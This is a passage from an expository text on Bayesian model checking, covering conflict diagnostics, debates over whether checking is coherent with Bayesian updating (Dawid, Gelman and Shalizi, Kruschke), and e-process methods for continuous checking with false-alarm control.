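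4. Draw many values of $\theta_2$ from the original $p(\theta_2\mid\theta_1)$, compute their scores, and take as the p-value the proportion at least as large as $S$.
5. Repeat for many draws of $\theta_1$, and combine the p-values.

The calibration works because a single posterior draw has the same distribution as a prior draw when the parameter comes from the prior and the data come from the likelihood at that parameter. A posterior draw that is unusual under the prior is therefore evidence of a fault in the model.

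With two separate sets of data, the result is only approximate because the draw of $\theta_1$ has its own error. Yang and colleagues' formulas for a simple normal model imply that, when the data are precise and the model is right, a single p-value falls below 0.05 about 11 per cent of the time with five groups and about 6 per cent with thirty.

The last step, combining the p-values, is difficult because they depend on one another. Yang and colleagues use two rules. One is an upper bound that allows for any dependence and tends to be conservative. The other, the half-Cauchy combination, transforms the p-values so that the smallest ones dominate the average.

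In their first simulation, they drew the means of five groups of ten observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation 5, then moved the mean of the third group. The table gives the results for that group.

| Mean of the third group | Half-Cauchy | Upper bound | Node splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moved | 0.998 | 0.586 | 0.351 |
| Moved to 15 | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| Moved to 20 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

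The new method did about as well as node splitting here, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that it is better for such a simple model. They designed it for models like the one in their second application, which estimates the severity of the pandemic strain's third wave in the UK. Node splitting was hard to use there because the separated parts of the model had posteriors with several peaks.

They tested whether the numbers of people moving from one level of severity to the next varied more than a binomial distribution allows. The intensive care data for people aged 65 and over showed the clearest sign of conflict, with combined values of 0.034 and 0.058. The intensive care values for ages 15 to 64 lay between 0.09 and 0.15. In two datasets simulated without any conflict, the lowest combined value was 0.17. The values from the real data are therefore unusually low, but a fixed threshold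 would be misleading because, under one of the combination rules, anything below 0.25 counts as some evidence of conflict, and several values from the conflict-free data fell below that.

The method takes a lot of computation because the analyst must refit part of the model for every draw of $\theta_1$. The analyst must also choose a suitable direction of expansion, but that direction then suggests a repair. For example, if the score for extra variation is large, the next step is to fit a model that estimates that variation.

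### Testing many nodes

An analyst who doesn't know where a conflict might be has to test many nodes, which makes a false alarm more likely. Tests on one graph are also usually correlated, because they share data. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2017), in *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework*, split several nodes at once and estimate the correlations between the resulting differences. They then compare each standardised difference with the distribution the largest one would have if there were no conflict anywhere.

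Presanis and colleagues applied this method to HIV among men who have sex with men in Poland. A global test gave a p-value of 0.001, so some part of the model was in conflict. The unadjusted p-values were 0.008 for the upper limit on the number of diagnosed infections and 0.039 for the number itself. After adjustment they were 0.175 and 0.058, so no single location in the model showed significant conflict at the usual 0.05 level. The adjustment also reversed their order, which may be a result of the normal approximation it uses, so Presanis and colleagues treat the adjusted values as exploratory.

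Part of the conflict came from priors that looked harmless. The number of diagnosed infections is the population, 15.7 million, multiplied by three unknown proportions. Each proportion had a uniform prior, so their product had a prior mean of one eighth, which implies nearly two million diagnosed infections. The count data supported a value far into the lower tail of the implied prior on that number.

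Leaving out one or two datasets at a time revealed a second conflict, between the counts of diagnosed infections and indirect survey estimates of the same number. The data on undiagnosed infections showed no conflict, but only because the other sources could not estimate that quantity without them.

How the analyst divides the evidence also affects the result, because two conflicting studies on the same side of a split can hide each other's effect. Presanis and colleagues tried five ways of dividing 24 trials of programmes to help people stop smoking. One division gave a 94.7 per cent probability of no conflict and another gave 23.4 per cent. The lower figure came mainly from comparisons involving group counselling, where a few small trials had produced implausibly large effects. Presanis and colleagues recommend trying several divisions rather than relying on one global test.

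### Responding to a conflict

A conflict p-value does not show which source is wrong. In the two-study example, the first estimate could be too low by 6, the second could be too high by 6, or each could be off by 3. Both could also be correct for different populations.

A third study only partly helps to identify the source of the conflict. Suppose it estimates 5.5, again with a standard error of 1. Comparing each study with the average of the other two gives differences of 4.7 standard errors for the study at 0, 2.7 for the one at 6 and 2.0 for the one at 5.5. All three differences are significant at the 5 per cent level, because the study at 0 lowers the average with which each of the other two is compared. The study at 0 differs most, which suggests that it is the source of the conflict, but the two that agree may share a bias.

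Presanis and colleagues list three ways to accommodate a conflict: exclude a source, add extra variation, or model the bias explicitly. The three approaches lead to very different answers for the original two studies.

| Response | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the studies unchanged | 3 | 0.71 |
| Drop the second study | 0 | 1 |
| Drop the first study | 6 | 1 |
| Multiply both standard errors by 4.2 | 3 | 3 |
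| Allow the second study a bias with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

Scaling up the standard errors makes the disagreement unsurprising without requiring a decision about which study is wrong, but it leaves little information about the quantity being estimated. Dropping a study or giving it a bias term produces a precise estimate, but that estimate is only as good as the reason for suspecting the study. Such reasons usually come from outside the model. In the 2009 influenza example, epidemiologists already believed that the official estimates were too low.

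Heavy-tailed distributions resolve some conflicts without a separate decision. If both studies have Cauchy errors with scale 1, the posterior has two peaks, at 0.17 and 5.83, which show the disagreement that the normal model hides. If the first study has normal errors instead, the posterior has a single peak near 0.34. As with the Cauchy prior and Cauchy noise in Gelman's example, the result depends on which part of the model has the heavy tails.

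With more than two sources, heavy tails pull the estimate toward the majority. For studies at 0, 5.5 and 6, all with Cauchy errors, the posterior density is about 27 times as high near 5.7 as at its smaller peak near 0. This is desirable if the errors are independent, but not if the two agreeing studies used the same faulty instrument. The estimate alone also doesn't show that the model has largely discounted a study, so an analyst who uses heavy tails still needs to compare the sources separately.

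## Whether model checking is coherent within Bayesian inference

The checks described so far can lead an analyst to revise or discard a model. Bayes' rule has no step for this, and some Bayesians have concluded that a consistent analyst should not do it. Gelman and Shalizi report meeting statisticians who were not interested in whether their models fitted the data, because they regarded the models as subjective and therefore not testable.

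### The argument against checking

The argument has three premises:

1. A coherent person changes their probabilities only by conditioning on what they have learned.
2. Discarding a model because of a small p-value is not conditioning.
3. A p-value depends on data that did not occur, and such data are irrelevant to what the observed data show.

If all three hold, an analyst who checks models has left Bayesian inference.

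The first premise rests on an argument about betting. A person's probabilities are coherent if no set of bets that they regard as fair would lose them money whatever happens. Someone who gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it stays dry, and would lose 20 pence either way. Coherent probabilities must obey the ordinary rules of probability, and applying the same test to bets that are called off unless some event occurs gives the rule for conditional probabilities. A coherent person's prior therefore fixes in advance how they will respond to every possible dataset.

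The coin model illustrates the second premise. Its two possible values for the probability of heads, 0.2 and 0.6, have probabilities that sum to 1, so conditioning can move probability from one value to the other but cannot lower both. Mark Schervish, whose 1995 textbook Gelman and Shalizi quote, concluded that pure significance tests have no place in Bayesian statistics. Rejecting a model that contains every distribution the analyst will consider means giving up on probability models altogether. If the analyst would consider others, they belong in the model, and the analyst should compute the posterior over the larger set.

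The third premise is the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data show about $\theta$ is in the likelihood function, so two results with proportional likelihood functions support the same conclusions. Suppose one analyst plans to toss a coin 20 times and gets 18 heads. Another plans to toss until the second tail, which arrives on the 20th toss. Both likelihoods are proportional to $\theta^{18}(1-\theta)^2$, so both reach the same posterior. But for a coin with heads probability 0.6, the first analyst's p-value is 0.0036 and the second's is 0.0008. The p-values differ only because the two plans allow different results that nobody observed.

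This third premise is the weakest. The likelihood principle governs comparisons between values of $\theta$ assuming that one of them is right, and it leaves open whether any of them is. A predictive p-value is also a probability that the model assigns, so a Bayesian can calculate it without incoherence. *Bickel's defense of significance testing on the basis of Bayesian model checking* (2021) describes how David Bickel builds on this point. A model may give a null hypothesis a substantial posterior probability despite a very low p-value, but the same model gave a low prior probability to seeing a p-value that low, and this conflict may be a reason to revise the model. The difficulty is that revising the model is not conditioning, as the second premise correctly states.

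### Dawid's calibration theorem

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

Let $\Pi$ be the forecaster's probability distribution over everything they might observe. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $f_i$ be the probability of rain on day $i$ under $\Pi$, given everything known the day before. A critic now picks a test set of days, with $\xi_i=1$ for the days in the set and $\xi_i=0$ for the rest. The critic can use any rule, such as "days with a forecast near 30 per cent" or "days after rain", but must decide on each day before seeing its outcome. After $k$ days,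 the proportion of rainy days in the test set and the average forecast for them are

$$p_k=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\xi_iY_i}{\sum_{i\le k}\xi_i},\qquad \bar f_k=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\xi_if_i}{\sum_{i\le k}\xi_i}$$

If the test set grows without limit, then $p_k-\bar f_k$ converges to zero with probability 1 under $\Pi$.

The proof uses the fact that, under $\Pi$, each error $Y_i-f_i$ has an expected value of zero given the past. If we divide the first error in the test set by 1, the second by 2 and so on, the running total is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present one. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and the squares of the weights add up to less than 1.65, so the variance of the total never exceeds 0.42. A martingale with bounded variance converges, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error converges to zero.

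Under the theorem, the forecaster has no coherent way to learn from a bad record. Suppose they name a median for each day's temperature, and 80 of 100 temperatures turn out higher. Under $\Pi$ the chance of this is about 6 in 10 billion. But they chose each median knowing the record so far, so they have no further reason to change the next one. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates, say by replacing a considered 30 per cent with 20 per cent, is incoherent.

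A prior and a likelihood together define a distribution such as $\Pi$, so the result applies to any Bayesian model used for sequential prediction. Under the model, every alarm is due to chance. An analyst can treat an alarm as evidence against the model only if they have given some probability to the model being wrong. Even then, the model and its alternatives together define a new $\Pi$, to which the theorem also applies. For example, an analyst who puts 99 per cent on one model and 1 per cent on another can learn from an alarm about the first model, but must attribute an alarm about the combined model to chance.

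Dawid found this hard to accept because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and it conflicts with Cromwell's rule, the principle that one should not give probability zero to anything that might happen. He advised treating one's own probabilities like the output of a medical diagnosis program, which doctors use while it works and modify or replace when its predictions don't match the record. He acknowledged that doing this is incoherent and isn't guaranteed to improve forecasts.

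Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but did not see it as a threat. He argued that no finite record can determine what happens in the limit, and that a person who had really specified $\Pi$ would already have decided how to respond to every record. He added that nobody could do this, because it would require anticipating all future data and theories. This concession matters more for model checking than his defence does, because if no analyst has a complete $\Pi$, the first premise describes an ideal that real analysts cannot follow, and their working model is only a stand-in for $\Pi$. The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without feedback a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under certain conditions.

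Kadane also pointed out that coherence is a weak requirement. A person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, uses this point to argue that rationality requires more than coherence. He borrows two further requirements from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Charity means interpreting other people as largely rational and right, and triangulation means testing one's beliefs against other people's and against a shared world. On this view, Bayes' theorem only relates beliefs within a system, and rational people must also check and rebuild the system. One of Sumpter's examples is a forecaster who uses the proportion of past shots that were goals as the probability that the next shot will score. After two shots, both misses, the forecaster gives the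 next shot no chance. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows that this rule passes one technical test of coherence, yet another rule has a lower expected loss whatever the true scoring rate.

The theorem also suggests how to build a check, because the critic can choose the test set. For the twenty binary outcomes discussed earlier, with a uniform prior on the probability of a 1, the forecast after $r$ ones in $n$ outcomes is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. These forecasts are nearly always calibrated overall, because they track the running proportion of 1s. But for the twelve outcomes that immediately followed a 0, the forecast probability of a 1 averaged 45 per cent, and only one of the twelve was a 1.

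### Criticism as a separate task

Box separated estimation from criticism, accepting that model checking differs from Bayesian updating. Criticism needs no new assumptions about the data, because the prior predictive distribution follows from the joint distribution the analyst has already specified. Box did not claim that the reasoning was Bayesian throughout. *Excursion 4 Tour IV* (2023), a set of notes on the philosophy of statistics, quotes his 1983 view that testing a model's assumptions requires frequentist significance tests.

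Gelman and Shalizi call model checking non-Bayesian but indispensable. They borrow the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a principal employs an agent whose interests may differ from the principal's. Here the agent is an imaginary Bayesian reasoner, approximated by software, that has a fixed set of hypotheses and learns only by conditioning. The principal is the scientist, who knows that the hypotheses are approximations. The agent must be coherent, and the scientist supervises it by checking the model.

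They support this with cases from their own work. Gelman and a colleague studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. The standard model assumed that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. A graph of the data and the fitted lines showed that the slopes differed. A revised model gave a completely different answer, which was that redistricting mainly brought partisan bias closer to zero, whichever party it had favoured. The two researchers were not considering any alternative model when the graph revealed the problem.

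Gelman and Shalizi link model checking to Karl Popper's view of science as attempted refutation. One of their examples is physics around 1900. Anomalies in Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and other failures had shown that Newtonian physics needed to change before relativity or quantum mechanics was available to replace it.

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, uses Mercury to argue the opposite. In his account, evidence eliminates a theory only when a rival gives the data a much higher probability, averaged over the rival's parameters. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, which made the observations probable. Proposing a similar planet inside Mercury's orbit failed to explain the anomaly in Mercury's motion, and general relativity, which predicted that anomaly without adjustable parameters,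 replaced Newton's theory.

The two accounts describe different stages. The misfit prompted the search for an explanation, and Costa's comparison could begin only after somebody had thought of Neptune or general relativity. But the Uranus case also supports his caution, because an analyst who discarded Newtonian gravity on seeing the misfit would have discarded the wrong assumption.

Deborah Mayo makes the same point in her commentary on Gelman and Shalizi. She welcomes their practice as a form of error statistics, her own account of evidence, in which passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed an error in the claim. The sampling distribution, which includes data that did not occur, makes it possible to calculate that probability. A small p-value shows only that something in the prior or the likelihood is wrong. Inferring a particular repair from it is a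 fallacy that her colleague Aris Spanos calls "error fixing". The repair suggested earlier for the twenty outcomes, making each one depend on the last, risks this fallacy because a probability that drifts over time would also produce few switches. Mayo recommends listing every assumption and testing them in a suitable order, with the likelihood before the prior.

In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) concede that they have no settled rule for deciding when a discrepancy is significant or what to do about it.

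### Comparison with a wider model

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, argues that model checking should stay within Bayesian inference, and that an analyst who sees a misfit should fit a wider model that includes the suspected pattern. He simulated 50 points from a curve with heavy-tailed noise and fitted a straight line with normal noise. The curvature was visible in a plot, but a discrepancy designed to measure it gave a p-value of 0.116. When he added a quadratic term and heavy-tailed noise, the 95 per cent interval for the quadratic coefficient ran from 0.20 to 0.26, excluding zero. He then searched for a discrepancy that would reject the wider model and found one with a p-value of 0.032, although that model had generated the data.

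The second result is a fair warning about choosing a discrepancy after seeing the data. The first is less damaging, since Kruschke's measure of curvature used only four of the 50 points. His method also relies on someone looking at the plot to decide which term to add. Kruschke accepts this, but argues that perception may itself be a kind of Bayesian inference over patterns the mind can recognise. Gelman and Shalizi reply by imagining an artificial intelligence that does Bayesian data analysis. It could fit models, and perhaps expand them from a stock of parts, but it would still need something to judge whether simulated and observed data differ in a way that matters. They say they would like to see this automated.

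Kruschke estimates the extra term instead of computing each model's posterior probability, because that probability can depend heavily on arbitrary features of the prior. Suppose we observe $y = 1$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the prior for its mean is centred at 0. Raising the prior standard deviation from 100 to 10,000 barely changes the posterior for the mean, but it divides $p(y)$ by about 100. The model's posterior odds relative to any other model fall by the same factor.

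Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, keep these comparisons but treat the set of models as provisional. They express beliefs as odds between models, which leaves open whether the probabilities of the listed models add up to 1, so odds of a million to one for model A over model B do not imply that A is almost certainly true. In the coin example, adding the hypothesis 0.9 leaves the odds for 0.6 over 0.2 unchanged, although the probability of 0.6 falls sharply. Model checks help the humble Bayesian judge whether such comparisons are useful for learning about the world, and find new models to add.

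This answers the second premise, because someone who never gave the list a probability of 1 can extend it without contradiction. However, odds alone do not yield a prediction. To give a probability of heads on the next toss, the analyst must average over the hypotheses with weights that add up to 1, and so must act as if the list were complete.

### The catch-all hypothesis

A Bayesian could try to complete the list with "none of these", but this catch-all needs a likelihood. The earlier coin example treated every heads probability as equally plausible. The table compares that choice with three others after 18 heads in 20 tosses. The catch-all has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and the two hypotheses that the heads probability is 0.2 or 0.6 share the rest equally.

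| What the catch-all assumes | Its posterior probability |
|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.1% |
| Every heads probability is equally plausible | 24% |
| The heads probability is 0.9 | 65% |
| This exact sequence was bound to occur | 99.9% |

Without a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis, its posterior probability could be anything from zero to 99.9 per cent, so the data provide no definite evidence about it. Specifying a likelihood turns the catch-all into another specific model, which can also be wrong. It can still be useful as a warning if the analyst spreads its likelihood over a wide range of plausible failures, but it does not make the list of models complete.

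### Whether a universal prior would make checks unnecessary

A more ambitious solution is a prior that includes every hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known candidate in the 1960s. It covers every process that a computer program can simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. If a program of $K$ bits describes the true process, this prior's total log score (to base 2) falls short of the true process's by at most about $K$, no matter how much data there is. An analyst with such a prior would have much less need to check for missing hypotheses.

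Nobody can compute the universal prior, however, and every computable substitute predicts some sequences badly. Dawid had wondered whether some coherent distribution might stay calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Suppose, for example, that it rains on every day when the forecast probability of rain is below one half, and on no other day. The forecasts then fail badly on at least one of these two sets of days. If the forecaster is a computer program, a slightly longer program can generate this weather. The universal prior therefore includes a hypothesis that predicts the weather perfectly, while its computable substitute keeps predicting it badly. Checks are still necessary, but they now test the computable approximation.

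Gelman and Shalizi raise a more practical objection. A prior over every model compatible with what scientists know would be too unwieldy to use or interpret, and even very flexible models make assumptions such as conditional independence. Fuchs (2026), in *Model Specification and Efficient Truth Convergence*, agrees that the full space is intractable and proposes "purposeful misspecification". For example, to test a treatment, the analyst considers only two hypotheses, no effect and the smallest effect that would matter, and stops collecting data when one reaches a posterior probability of 95 per cent. This controls the error rate if one of the two is right. If the true effect lies between them, the posterior will still reach 95 per cent for one of them, so the analyst has to refine the hypotheses afterwards, as Fuchs intends.

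### Revising a model after seeing the data

Revision has a statistical drawback even if it is philosophically acceptable. In another comment on Gelman and Shalizi, the statistician Stephen Senn imagines two Bayesians, one who reaches a model only after several failed checks and another who was certain of that model from the start. Both end with the same posterior, although only the first had to search for the model. Senn worries less about checks that lead to a richer model, since this usually adds uncertainty, than about a simple model that happens to pass. Using that model as if one had always known it to be true understates the uncertainty.

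Senn also asks what happens when data arrive in stages. In a trial with 200 patients, a Bayesian who updates after the first 100 and again after the rest reaches the same posterior as one who updates once at the end. If both also check their models, they might not agree, because a check after the first 100 patients could lead the first analyst to a different model.

Gelman and Shalizi accept that the properties of the chosen model differ from those of the whole procedure that led to it. They do not know how much this matters, and suggest studying the question first in special cases where a fixed rule decides whether to keep a model.

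In one such case, two studies measure the same quantity, each with a standard error of 1. The simple model treats both as unbiased and averages them. If they differ significantly at the 5 per cent level, the analyst switches to a wider model that allows the second study any bias, which amounts to using the first study alone. When neither study is biased, the resulting 95 per cent intervals contain the true value about 94 per cent of the time. When the second study is biased by 2, the check detects the bias only 29 per cent of the time, and the intervals contain the true value about 77 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 71 per cent without checking. An analyst who used the wider model from the start would get 95 per cent coverage, but with intervals 41 per cent wider than those of the simple model.

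## Controlling false alarms when a model is checked continuously

Repeating a check whenever new data arrive makes a false alarm more likely, even if the model is correct. *Bayes with No Shame* gives a simulated example with 200 tosses of a fair coin. The analyst tests for fairness after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, each time with a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent. At least one of the five tests raised an alarm in 16.5 per cent of 10,000 simulations. An e-process, a running measure of evidence designed for continuous checking, raised a false alarm in 3.1 per cent.

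A test repeated indefinitely at a fixed level as data accumulate will eventually reject a true model. If the analyst tests at the 5% level each time the dataset has grown a hundredfold, nearly all the data at each test are new, so the results are almost independent. The chance that a true model passes $k$ tests is then about $0.95^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Additional tests in between can only add false alarms.

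The false alarm rate can be high long before that limit. Hao and Chan (2026), in *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings*, repeated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the observed cumulative distribution with the model's, after every observation. It rejected a true model in 60 to 63 per cent of simulations within 2,500 observations and in 64 to 66 per cent within 5,000. Lowering the cutoff to $0.05/t$ at look $t$ does not solve the problem, because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without bound. That rule gave false alarms 7 to 8 per cent of the time. A cutoff that falls with $1/t^2$ kept the rate near 1.5 per cent but had little power.

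### Betting against a model

E-processes come from a betting game described in *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026). A bettor starts with £1 and bets on each observation before seeing it, at odds that are fair if the model is right. The bettor reinvests everything and can never owe money. If the bettor grows rich, either the model is wrong or the bettor was very lucky.

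An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is right. The payoff from staking £1 on one observation is an e-value. The bettor's capital in a fair game is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. An e-process is a running non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the bettor stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only the data seen so far. Capital in a fair game meets this condition. A series of e-values, each valid at its own sample size, may not meet it, because the bettor could wait for an unusually large one and stop there.

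Suppose the model gives a coin a heads probability of 0.6, and the bettor suspects 0.9. Each toss multiplies the bettor's capital by the bettor's probability of the outcome divided by the model's, which is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for a head and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for a tail. The bet is fair under the model because the expected multiplier is $0.6\times1.5+0.4\times0.25=1$. Seven heads in a row turn £1 into £17.09. An eighth head would raise that to £25.63, and a tail would cut it to £4.27.

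### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville showed in 1939 how large the capital must be before the analyst raises an alarm. Let $E_t$ be the capital after $t$ observations, and let $\alpha$ be the false alarm rate the analyst will accept.

1. The bettor decides to stop as soon as the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, or after $n$ observations if it has not done so by then.
2. No stopping rule can make a fair game favourable, so the expected capital at the stopping time is at most £1.
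3. The capital is at least $1/\alpha$ in the cases where it reached the target and at least zero in all others. The expected capital is therefore at least $\frac1\alpha\Pr(\text{target reached by } n)$.
4. Combining the last two steps gives $\Pr(\text{target reached by } n)\le\alpha$.
5. This holds for every $n$, so it also holds without a time limit:

$$\Pr\left(E_t\ge\frac1\alpha\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

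The analyst can check the model after every observation and raise an alarm when the e-process reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Ville's inequality, which justifies this threshold, also underlies a proposed bound on harm from AI systems and some monitors for deployed neural networks.

With 18 heads in 20 tosses, the bettor in the example ends with $1.5^{18}\times0.25^2$, or about £92, whatever the order of the tosses, so the alarm must have sounded by the twentieth toss. The reciprocal, 1/92 or 0.011, is a p-value that remains valid when the model is checked continuously. It is about three times the p-value of 0.004 from a test planned for exactly twenty tosses.

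Low capital is not evidence for the model. As Chugg and colleagues point out, a bettor who never risks anything keeps the starting £1 however wrong the model is. A bettor can also lose money against a wrong model by betting badly. Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the true probability is 0.7. A bettor who bets as if it were 0.9 will almost certainly lose nearly everything in the long run.

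### Betting against a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model usually has an unknown parameter, and each value of $\theta$ implies different odds, so there is no single set of odds to bet against. One option is to use the model's prior predictive distribution. If a rival forecaster predicts each observation from the earlier ones, the ratio of their running likelihoods is

$$E_t=\frac{q(y_1,\dots,y_t)}{p(y_1,\dots,y_t)}$$

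where $q$ is the rival's probability for the data and $p$ is the model's prior predictive probability. If the rival is also a Bayesian model, this is a Bayes factor. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, stress that its expected value is 1 under the prior predictive distribution, not necessarily under each parameter value.

In the two-hypothesis coin model, the heads probability is either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal prior weight, so the model predicts heads on the first toss with probability 0.4. On a stake of 1, a bettor who gives heads probability 0.9 receives 2.25 for a head and 1/6 for a tail. The expected payoff is 1.42 if the heads probability is 0.6 and 0.58 if it is 0.2. This averages to 1 under the prior, but a bettor facing a 0.6 coin expects to profit even though the model contains the truth.

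Ville's inequality then limits the false alarm rate, averaged over the prior, to 5 per cent. For a 0.6 coin alone, the limit is 10 per cent, because that hypothesis has half the prior weight. For a parameter value with very little prior weight, the inequality may give almost no protection. So an alarm can result from a prior-data conflict as well as a wrong likelihood, as with Box's check.

Universal inference, which Larry Wasserman and colleagues introduced in 2020, provides a guarantee for every parameter value. It replaces the prior predictive probability with the highest likelihood that any parameter value gives to the data so far:

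$$U_t=\frac{q(y_1,\dots,y_t)}{\max_\theta\,p(y_1,\dots,y_t\mid\theta)}$$

The maximum likelihood is at least as large as the likelihood at the true $\theta$, so $U_t$ never exceeds the capital of someone betting against that true value. The bet is fair, so this capital, and therefore $U_t$, reaches 20 with probability at most 5 per cent, whichever $\theta$ is true.

Universal inference has less power than the Bayes factor, as the twenty binary outcomes with three switches illustrate. Suppose an analyst had chosen the earlier model with an unknown probability of switching as the rival before seeing the outcomes. The Bayes factor against the independent model with its own uniform prior passes 20 at the eighteenth outcome and ends at 42. With universal inference, the final value is only 10.8, and there is no alarm. The gap generally widens with more data and more parameters, since the logarithm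 of the ratio between the two denominators grows by roughly $\tfrac12\log t$ per parameter in regular models. A model whose parameters can be set to give any discrete dataset probability 1 can never fail this test.

Chugg and colleagues describe an e-value called the numeraire. For a single fixed rival, it is never smaller than the universal inference e-value and is sometimes larger, but it generally works only for a planned sample size. In some models, a particular prior removes the difficulty. For normal data with unknown standard deviation $\sigma$, a prior proportional to $1/\sigma$ in both hypotheses makes the usual Bayes factor for a zero mean an e-process for every $\sigma$.

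### Checks without a named rival

The analyst does not have to believe that the rival distribution produced the data. In 2005, Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev tested random number generators by compressing the generators' output with ordinary file-compression software. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the chance of saving $k$ or more bits is at most $2^{-k}$. Chugg and colleagues explain that the number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of an e-value, so saving five bits corresponds to an e-value of 32. The compression program implies a rival distribution, but nobody would propose it to explain how the bits arose.

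For continuous data, the analyst can bet on the probability integral transforms used earlier to test calibration. Each transform, $u_t$, is the probability that the model, given the earlier data, assigns to values at or below the new observation. If the model is right, including its prior, the $u_t$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The analyst can bet on any other distribution over that interval. For example, the payoff $1/(2\sqrt u)$ averages 1 when $u$ is uniform and is larger for smaller values, so $u=0.01$ multiplies the capital by 5 and $u=1$ halves it.

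The same payoff can convert p-values from new batches of data into an e-process, provided each p-value is valid given the earlier batches. Three successive batches with p = 0.03 give $2.89^3\approx24$, which is enough for an alarm. A single batch would need a p-value of 0.0006 to raise one. E-values made this way usually grow much more slowly than those designed for the problem.

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, make a weaker assumption. They test whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. The analyst scores each observation for how unusual it is and ranks the newest score among all those so far, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the ranks, suitably scaled, are independent and uniform, so the analyst can test exchangeability by betting that they aren't. The test can detect drift or dependence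 on earlier outcomes, but it can't detect that a coin's constant heads probability is 0.9 instead of the model's 0.6.

Hao and Chan's e-spacings test uses the gaps among the transformed values. Let $D$ be the length of the widest gap so far. If the model is right, the next value falls in that gap with probability $D$. If the model is wrong, the widest gap tends to form where real data are rarer than the model predicts, so the next value is less likely to land there. The bettor therefore uses a smaller probability, $\hat D=(\log t)/t$ at observation $t$. The bet multiplies the capital by $\hat D/D$ if the value lands in the gap and by $(1-\hat D)/(1-D)$ if it does not. At the hundredth observation $\hat D$ is 0.046, so with a gap of 0.10 these factors are 0.46 and 1.06.

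A second version bets on a set of the wider gaps, which helps when the model is wrong over a broad range. A third switches to whichever version has earned more so far. In simulations with a correct model, all the versions had false alarm rates between 2 and 5 per cent. The test did especially well when the real distribution had two narrow notches where observations were scarce, a mismatch that kernel-based e-process tests almost never detected. For shifted normal data, its power was similar to theirs. Hao and Chan found no test that was best in every case.

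Hao and Chan also applied the e-spacings test to sensor drift. The dataset contains 13,910 measurements from 16 chemical sensors exposed to six gases, in ten successive batches. They used the first three batches as a reference and adjusted the readings for the type and concentration of gas. They then compared 120 later readings with randomly chosen reference readings for the same gas. The e-spacings test raised an alarm at the 17th comparison, in the fifth batch, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a falling cutoff did not raise one until the 88th, in the ninth batch.

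That run was unusually quick. Over 1,000 repetitions with different random choices, the e-spacings test detected drift 91 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on how it combined the sensor readings, compared with 76 per cent for the other test. It took an average of 65 to 69 comparisons to raise an alarm, against 98 for the other test, counting runs without an alarm as 120 comparisons.

### Many checks at once

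An analyst rarely knows in advance how a model will fail, so the simplest solution with e-processes is to divide the initial £1 among several bettors and add up their capital. The total is still an e-process, even if the bets are strongly dependent. This avoids the difficulty that arose with score discrepancies, where dependent p-values had to be combined.

*Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) applies this approach to simulations of physical systems. In an inverse problem, the analyst infers a hidden quantity, such as the friction beneath a glacier, from its visible effects. Residuals, the differences between observations and predictions, can form a pattern that indicates a wrong model even when they are no larger than the expected noise. Many analysts accept a fit with residuals that small.

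Kazlauskaite's method divides the stake equally among 156 bettors. Each bets on one of 13 smooth patterns in the residuals, with one of 12 combinations of size and sign. The total capital is always at least 1/156 of what the best bettor would have had with the full stake, so not knowing the right pattern lowers the log capital by at most $\log156$, or about 5. Doubling the number of bettors would raise this bound by only 0.7. An error that matches none of the patterns can go undetected.

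In one experiment, the model's error was little more than half the size of the noise. A common rule that compares the typical residual with 1.5 times the noise level accepted the model in all 200 runs, although one of the model's predictions was wrong by 15 per cent. The e-process detected the fault in every run, after a median of 44.5 of the 501 observations. Tests on the complete dataset also detected it every time. When the model was correct, the e-process raised one false alarm in 200 runs.

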